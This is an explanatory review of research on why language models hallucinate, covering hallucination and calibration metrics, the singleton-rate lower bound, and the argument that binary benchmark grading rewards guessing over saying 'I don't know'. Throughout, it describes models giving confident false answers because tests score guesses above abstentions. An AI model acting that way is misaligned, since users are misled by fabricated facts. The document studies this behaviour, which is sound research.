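# Empirical evidence testing statistical explanations of language model hallucination

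## What hallucination and calibration mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, or fragments of words called tokens, and picking among them. Its output is nearly always fluent but only sometimes true. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from such a model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January).

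There are two proposed statistical explanations for such errors. One is that some facts occur too rarely in the first stage of training for a model to learn them. The other is that models learn to guess when they are trained towards tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A rival explanation is that many errors concern facts the model has stored but fails to retrieve. Testing any of these claims requires a count of hallucinations and often a measure of the model's confidence, and different methods of obtaining them do not always give the same results.

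### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

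Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts paired with the answers they want and continue next-token training on those answers. SFT teaches the model the form of a helpful reply. The example answers may also contain facts that the base model never learned.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate model to predict these choices by scoring answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The scores are based on what people prefer, and a person who cannot check a date may well prefer an answer that includes one.

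Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces human preference with an automatic test. A script compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code to see whether it works. The model generates many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers also have to decide how to reward an abstention, such as "I don't know", and the simplest choice is to give it zero, the same as a wrong answer.

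### Three rates with one name

Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error, and 23 percent distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

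Tests of factual recall mostly ask short questions with a single right answer. A typical one is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A grading model sorts each response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. The simplest measure based on these grades is the overall error rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions. OpenAI calls this the "rate of hallucination" and reports 75 percent on SimpleQA for o4-mini and 26 percent for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 24 and 22 percent, but o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52 percent.

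Other studies leave the correct answers out of the denominator. The wrong share of misses is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of misses, where a miss is any question that the model answered wrongly or abstained from. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, defines its hallucination rate this way and also counts partially correct answers as misses. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, uses a similar ratio.

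The two rates can put the same two models in opposite order. Suppose that models A and B each answer the same invented set of 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Overall error rate | Wrong share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 25/100 = 25% | 25/30 = 83% |
| Model B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 35/100 = 35% | 35/70 = 50% |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers than model B because it answers correctly more often. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it nearly always gives a wrong answer, while model B abstains half the time. The overall error rate equals one minus accuracy, multiplied by the share of misses (questions not answered correctly) that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. The two measures can therefore rank two models differently only if their accuracy differs. Jackson and colleagues found 39 percent accuracy for both GPT-5 (at its high reasoning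 setting) and Grok 4. Wrong answers made up 81 percent of GPT-5's misses and 64 percent of Grok 4's, or about 49 and 39 percent of all questions, so Grok 4 does better on both measures.

The ranking of real models can depend on the denominator used for the error rate. In the results that Wei and colleagues published, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 48.1 percent of all questions wrongly, and the smaller o1-mini answered 63.4 percent wrongly. But o1-preview does worse when the denominator is only the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Wrong answers made up 84 percent of these for o1-preview and 69 percent for o1-mini.

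The better rate to use depends on the claim being tested. The pretraining account predicts how often a base model errs overall. The scoring account concerns what a model does when it lacks the answer, so the share of misses that are wrong answers is more relevant there. That share is hard to compare across models, because two models rarely miss the same questions and the stronger one may be left with the harder or more misleading ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent of its misses. This rate doesn't show how many questions the model missed.

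Both rates fall to zero for a model that never answers, so neither is very informative without accuracy. Some models do abstain heavily. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions on *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of facts about people, places and other entities. Some papers report another ratio, wrong answers as a share of attempted answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports this separately from its hallucination rate, which is the overall error rate.

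The percentages also depend on the grading rules. SimpleQA's grader counts a wrong name as incorrect even when the response adds that the model is not sure, whereas Kim and colleagues would class the same response as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. The choice of questions also affects the percentages. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong, so an error rate on SimpleQA does not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

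Longer texts can mix true and false statements, so studies of free generation report the share of statements that are false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and had annotators check every statement against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its biographies. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent.

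The remaining 41.7 percent is not all false. Annotators marked nearly a quarter of it as irrelevant, and a true statement may be missing from Wikipedia. The score excludes abstentions (ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the requests). It also doesn't reward completeness, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Conversely, on the HalluHard benchmark, models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers with more claims, which left more room for error, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

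### Reading a model's confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that has 70 percent confidence in every answer and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

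Rain forecasts come with a number attached. For a language model, the researcher has to choose where to find one.

**Token probabilities** are numbers the model already computes to produce text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 therefore has probability 0.72. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because more terms are multiplied, so some researchers take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.85 here. The model also divides probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1985" and "in 1985". Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the researcher only needs the probabilities of the letters A to D.

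**Agreement among repeated samples** can be used to measure a model's confidence without access to its internal numbers. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times, grouped identical answers, and took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. If 80 of the 100 responses give the same year, the confidence is 80 percent.

**A percentage stated in words** is the easiest measure of a model's confidence to obtain. Researchers prompt the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. The model generates this percentage as text, so it may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

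These measures of confidence can give different results for the same model. When Wei and colleagues compared two of them on SimpleQA, every model they tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified, but the frequency with which o1-preview gave an answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without specifying the measure used.

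*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a further distortion, which occurs when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name one of Jupiter's four largest moons might spread its probability evenly over all four. Each answer then has a confidence of 25 percent, although the model is almost certain to be right.

### Expected calibration error

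The usual summary of calibration in one number is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins, |B_m| the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) the fraction of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) their average confidence. Twenty invented answers in three bins give:

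| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4/20 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Middle | 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 6/20 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| High | 10 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 10/20 × 0.20 = 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.18, so confidence and accuracy differ by 18 percentage points on average. The ECE does not show the direction of the error, which is underconfidence in the low bin and overconfidence in the other two.

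ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all twenty answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.68 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.08. The model is the same, but underconfidence on some answers now cancels overconfidence on others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the measure's main defects and note that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. ECE values are hard to compare between studies that use different bins or measure confidence differently.

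Some studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE if all its confidences are too high by the same amount.

Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Much of what is known about calibration comes from outside researchers, who often cannot see token probabilities, or from studies of older models.

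### Correlations across facts and changes to the training data

Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore on biographies fell from 80 to 16 percent as the subjects became rarer. This is a correlation across facts, and obscure people differ from famous ones in more than how often the training text mentions them. For instance, their Wikipedia articles are likely to be shorter, so a true statement about them is less likely to be supported there. PerplexityAI, which could look people up with a search engine, also lost half of its score on the rarest subjects, so something besides exposure during training probably contributed.

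Min and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with another finding, that statements late in a biography are less often correct than early ones. The correlation fits two explanations, since texts may put widely known facts first or an early mistake may lead to later ones.

An experiment that changes the training data can separate such explanations. A researcher could invent a thousand people, give each a random birthday, and randomly assign half of them to appear once in the training text and the other half fifty times. The researcher would then ask the trained model for every birthday. The only systematic difference between the halves is repetition, so a clear gap in error rates must come from repetition. But pretraining a large model costs too much to repeat for each condition, so these experiments tend to use small models and artificial text, and the effects they find may be larger or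 smaller in a commercial system.

The distinction applies to post-training too. Two released models that abstain at different rates usually also differ in size, data and reward, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version removes the differences in pretraining, but still combines the effects of SFT and every kind of reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of the reward for abstention, a researcher has to train the same starting model twice and change only that reward.

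## The statistical account and what it predicts

The pretraining account concerns arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining* being published in 1977. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the term "systematic" for facts that a model can work out from a rule. For example, a model can learn from enough examples how numbers compare and correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523, even if that comparison never appeared in its training text.

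Any training corpus leaves out some arbitrary facts, and new text of the same kind keeps introducing them. The next obituary, for instance, may give a birthday that appears nowhere in the corpus. A base model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, so a model that imitates obituaries well will give birthdays for people it has no information about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala turned this argument into a lower bound on the hallucination rate, which holds even if every statement in the training data is true. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that answer questions and can abstain.

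### How facts seen once estimate the facts not seen

The missing mass is the total probability of the true statements that the training sample does not contain. It is the chance that the next statement from the same source would be new. It cannot be calculated directly because the missing statements have not been collected, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample.

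Suppose a corpus contains 100 statements of birthdays. Eight people's birthdays appear ten times each, and twenty people's appear once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that none of the other 99 mention the same person. The next statement from the same source should have roughly the same chance of concerning someone new, so the missing mass is about 20 percent.

This estimate is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. Its denominator is the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts. In the example, the rate is 20 percent (20/100), even though 71 percent of the people (20 of 28) appear only once.

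The estimate is accurate for large samples. With N independent examples, it lies within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ. For 99 percent certainty, γ is 0.01, and the margin is about 0.6 percentage points for a million examples. For 100 examples it is 60 points, so the numbers above only illustrate the idea.

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a corpus covering much of the web can contain many facts only once, because developers work hard to remove duplicates, and because public meeting notes and similar pages contain plenty of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They also point out that in many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the sample gets. If facts follow such a distribution, collecting more text will not bring the singleton rate to zero.

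### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala analyse a simplified model of the world in which each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and the model generates text without a prompt. Their simplest result holds for any training method, with at least 99 percent probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

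The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false piece of information, and n is the number of training documents.

Miscalibration here compares the model's output with real text, not its confidence with its accuracy on a set of questions. If a model is calibrated, the pieces of information it generates with about the same probability appear in real text with that probability on average. Miscalibration is a distance from this ideal, between 0 and 1. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish, so Kalai and Vempala measure calibration over pieces of information instead.

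The term with the factor 300 is small when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Nearly every combination of person, dish, restaurant and day is false, so the ratio of true to false statements is tiny. But each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes the term 300/364, or about 0.82. At 99 percent certainty, the formula therefore gives no floor for birthdays when the singleton rate is 20 percent. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), which tested the bound, calls the last two terms negligible for realistic data sizes. This is true for lunches, but more data does not shrink the ratio for birthdays.

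The last term covers sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate. With a million documents, it is 0.7 percentage points.

A calibrated model makes errors because it must assign probability to statements it has not seen. If the missing mass is 20 percent, true but unseen statements make up 20 percent of new text, and the model must give about that much probability to the groups of statements they belong to. It cannot distinguish the true statements in these groups from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so almost all of the 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

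A model that only repeats its training documents makes no errors. It also assigns zero probability to new statements, so its miscalibration is at least 20 percentage points, which eliminates the lower bound on its error rate.

Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a much higher floor in general. They describe a procedure that memorises every fact in the training data, repeats these facts most of the time, and otherwise, with a probability equal to the singleton rate, picks at random among all the statements it has not seen. The resulting model is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

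This procedure makes no errors on the singletons, because it has memorised them. All its errors are statements absent from the training data. The theorem uses singletons to estimate how much is missing from that data, and it doesn't imply that a model will get a fact wrong because the fact appeared only once.

*Innovation* (2026) concludes from the 2024 results that a calibrated model must hallucinate and that its hallucination rate roughly equals the missing mass. The inequality supports only a lower bound on that rate. For example, a model that picks uniformly among all possible statements is perfectly calibrated by Kalai and Vempala's definition, but it is almost always wrong.

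### From generating answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general bound by comparing the task of generating valid outputs with the task of judging whether a given output is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. If a calibrated model generates few errors, its probabilities can be used to judge validity accurately. So where validity is hard to judge, a calibrated model must generate errors.

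1. Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only valid outputs. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to outputs in E.
2. Build a test in which half of the examples come from the training distribution and carry the label "valid". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.
3. Turn the model into a judge. If it gives an output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the verdict is "valid". Otherwise the verdict is "error".
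4. Measure how often the verdict is wrong. This is the misclassification rate, err_IIV.

The two error rates then satisfy

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ is a calibration term. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all outputs above the threshold and the probability of those same outputs in the training text.

The proof treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. The judge wrongly accepts an erroneous output when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each such output makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

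The judge wrongly rejects a valid output when the model gives it probability 1/|E| or less. If such outputs have total probability P in the training text, they add P/2 to the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, the model must put at least P − δ on outputs below the threshold. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, and adding the two cases gives the inequality.

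A birthday example shows how tight the inequality can be. A model might have no information about a person's birthday, never abstain, and spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_IIV is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

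To connect this floor to the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers never appear in the training data. Training reveals nothing about these answers, so they might as well have been drawn at random afterward. The judge is therefore wrong half the time on average on such a question, whatever verdicts it gives. Doubling that error rate gives one, so these questions contribute their full probability to the floor. Their total probability is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

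### Why the calibration term should be small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to each piece of training text. Let A be the set of outputs above the threshold, p̂(A) their total probability under the model, and p(A) their total probability in the training text. Now multiply the model's probability for every output in A by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to one. The loss changes by

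$$\ln\bigl(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\ln s$$

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. Suppose outputs in A make up 80 percent of the training text but only 70 percent of what the model generates. Then δ is 0.10, and raising their probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. Once training reaches a minimum, no such adjustment can reduce the loss further, so δ should be near zero. This requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a mild condition for a large neural network.

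It is also a weak form of calibration. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all outputs has δ = 0 without learning anything. δ concerns a single threshold, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all levels of confidence. A model could therefore have a small δ and a large ECE. Both papers reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but Kalai and Vempala note that these plots use a multiple-choice test and not their own measure. The slope argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, which optimises something other than cross-entropy.

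### A worked example with a singleton rate of 20 percent

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with an example. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. They chose the 20 percent figure for illustration and did not measure it in a real corpus. Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all lunch posts might appear only once is also a guess.

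The full theorem subtracts several terms from the singleton rate, sr. With at least 99 percent probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". That term comes to 0.5 percentage points. If δ is zero, the floor depends on the number of training examples N as follows:

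| Training examples | Finite-sample term (points) | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 18.9% |

The floor rises above zero only at about 327,000 examples. This figure counts only statements about birthdays, because the 20 percent is a share of those statements.

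Much of this requirement comes from rounding in the proof. Adding up the intermediate steps in the paper's appendix without the final simplification gives a finite-sample term of about 3.9 points at a million examples, instead of 11.8. The floor then appears at roughly 31,000 examples. Web-scale pretraining easily reaches either number, but a small laboratory experiment may not. An experiment with a few thousand invented facts can show whether errors follow the singleton rate, but a result below that rate would not contradict the theorem.

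The same theorem gives a ceiling on the error rate of the best calibrated model, similar to the one given by the memorising procedure of 2024. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1 percent. The floor of 18.0 percent is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The 20 percent floor also depends on which questions people ask. The theorem assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data, where famous people appear far more often than others. Users who ask only about celebrities should see an error rate below the floor, and users who ask mostly about private individuals should see a rate above it.

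### Assumptions

The bounds rest on four main assumptions, and real training data meet none of them exactly.

- The training examples are independent samples from a source that does not change. Real web pages copy one another, and facts go out of date. The guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate depends on independence.
- Everything in the training data is true. Kalai and colleagues expect false statements in the data to push error rates higher still, so this assumption probably makes the floor too low.
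- The facts are arbitrary. In the 2025 version, each correct answer is a uniformly random choice, independent of all the others. The 2024 version assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have equal expected probability. Kalai and Vempala admit that people with predictable lunches would break this, because a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. They also prove a version without the assumption about probabilities, but the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods is then multiplied by the number of documents. As *Innovation* points out, a bound of this form becomes empty once the corpus is large enough.
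- False statements far outnumber true ones. A yes/no question has one right and one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the general inequality gives no floor. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, which needs no calibration term.

Among other simplifications, Kalai and Vempala (2024) assume one fact per document, and Kalai and colleagues (2025) assume a single way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that allowing several wordings per fact would, if anything, lead to more hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala are less sure of the overall effect of relaxing their assumptions. They write that several facts in one document might make models hallucinate less, in which case their bounds would not apply.

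### Errors that the bound does not cover

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, and the singleton rate may not explain them. Researchers want their work to be found, so a typical paper is listed on a personal page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that few references are singletons and that pretraining does not make inventing references statistically necessary. They suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible, since a model has to store references alongside everything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper. They add that it does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a lower bound on errors and so allows any number of additional ones.

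That defence is correct, but it limits what the singleton rate can explain. A high error rate on facts with a low singleton rate cannot count against the bound. Such errors have to be explained by another part of the theory, which also allows for models that represent a task poorly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The error does not involve a missing fact, as the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one D.

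Kalai and colleagues also list false statements in the training data, questions unlike anything in it, and problems too hard to compute as sources of error. Country capitals appear so often in the training data that their singleton rate is zero. The bound is therefore uninformative for capitals, and they note that models rarely get them wrong.

The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not apply to this program because it isn't a calibrated model of its training text.

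### Testable predictions

Four predictions follow from the account, some more directly than others.

1. Errors fall as a fact's frequency rises. A fact that one would expect to find once in a corpus of a given size is absent from 37 percent of such corpora. If one would expect to find it five times, it is absent from only 0.7 percent. This explains why obscure facts should produce more errors overall. It does not explain a difference between facts that a model saw once and facts that it saw fifty times, because the theorem is compatible with perfect memory for both. For that, the account needs the further assumption that models often fail to store a fact after one exposure.

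2. The singleton rate sets a floor for calibrated base models. If researchers raise the singleton rate in the training data and keep everything else the same, the lowest achievable hallucination rate should rise with it. A well-calibrated base model whose hallucination rate was clearly below the singleton rate, by more than the finite-sample terms, would contradict the theorem's assumptions. Kalai and Vempala warn that their measure of miscalibration may be intractable to compute for real models and suggest artificial data in which each fact has one standard description.

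3. Base models are calibrated. This is an empirical claim about what training achieves in practice, and the floor depends on it. If δ were 0.20 in ordinary base models, a singleton rate of 20 percent would imply nothing about their errors.

4. A model can get below the floor only through miscalibration or abstention. In the 2025 theorem, abstaining more often than the training text does is itself a form of miscalibration. Suppose the training text always gives a date, the singleton rate is 20 percent, and a model answers correctly about everyone it has seen and says "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors, and its δ is about 0.20, which cancels the floor. Miscalibration alone doesn't guarantee fewer errors, though. A model that gives one wrong date for each person with full confidence has a δ of 1 and is always wrong. Post-training that reduces hallucination should therefore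 move the model away from the statistics of its training text, and whether it moves towards abstention or towards confident guessing may depend on how developers grade its answers.

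## The incentive account and what it predicts

A base model guesses when it lacks a fact, but post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In the second half of their 2025 paper, they try to explain why confident guessing persists after post-training. They argue that most tests developers use to compare models have binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that does well on such tests behaves like a student who answers every exam question because a blank earns nothing.

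### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right.

1. Answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average.
2. Abstaining earns 0 points, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the set of plausible answers is finite and that the grader accepts at least one of them. The answers' chances of being right must then add up to at least one, so at least one answer has a nonzero chance. For a stranger's birthday, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

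This proof is about whether to answer or abstain, so it doesn't show that a model should sound certain. If a grader checks only the final answer, "possibly 1985" gets the same score as "1985". Binary grading is therefore a better explanation for models' failure to abstain than for their failure to hedge.

### The audit of benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Eight came from two public rankings of models, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a model that abstains scores the same as one that submits a fix that doesn't work.

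WildBench, the tenth, uses other language models to score replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining.

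Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some of them reward "I don't know". A few of the nine also barely test factual recall. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

Developers can also use other measures. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in 2026 Anthropic used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The audit is good evidence that headline scores don't account for abstention, but it doesn't show that developers ignore it.

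### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

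With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which contradicts its own formula.) The expected scores for answering are:

| Chance of being right | Binary grading | Error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 30 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on the other 40, it gets about 72 right and 28 wrong in total. Under binary grading, it scores about 72 points by guessing and 60 by abstaining. With the penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, guessing scores about 72 − 84 = −12, while abstaining still scores 60.

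A confidence threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of one point for an error, a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of nine points, and a threshold of zero to ordinary binary grading. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error also makes answering worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence.

Several national exams penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the diagnosis isn't new either, and says the new part is the claim that different training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues' main addition to earlier penalty schemes is that the prompt should state the penalty. Otherwise, a model that abstains often scores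 best under a high penalty and one that rarely abstains scores best under a low penalty, so developers have to guess which behaviour the test rewards. Stating the penalty lets one model be the best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to mainstream benchmarks, rather than creating new tests of hallucination. It contrasts hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single extra test can discourage that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other benchmarks. Abstaining, however, lowers its score on every benchmark with binary grading.

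Other researchers have used similar scoring without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points for an error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80 percent, and tests commercial systems that search documents before answering. The systems receive only the questions, so the scores reflect how they abstain by default.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) requires a probability with every answer and doesn't allow abstention. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time gets its best expected score by stating 60 percent. This rewards stated confidence that matches accuracy at every level, without a threshold, but it doesn't specify when a model should withhold a guess.

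### From grading to behaviour

For binary grading to explain hallucination in released models, four things have to be true. Kalai and colleagues support them with different kinds of evidence:

1. *Influential benchmarks use binary grading.* The audit checks this directly.
2. *Developers train or select models for those scores.* Kalai and colleagues say that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. As evidence they cite reports in which Google and OpenAI publish results on the audited benchmarks. Publishing a score shows that a company cares about it, but not how it affected training.
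3. *This pressure removes abstention.* The proof shows that the highest-scoring strategy never abstains. Whether training actually produces that strategy is a separate question, which the paper does not test.
4. *Different grading would restore abstention.* The 2025 paper argues for this without an experiment. In a talk that December, Santosh Vempala described his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical".

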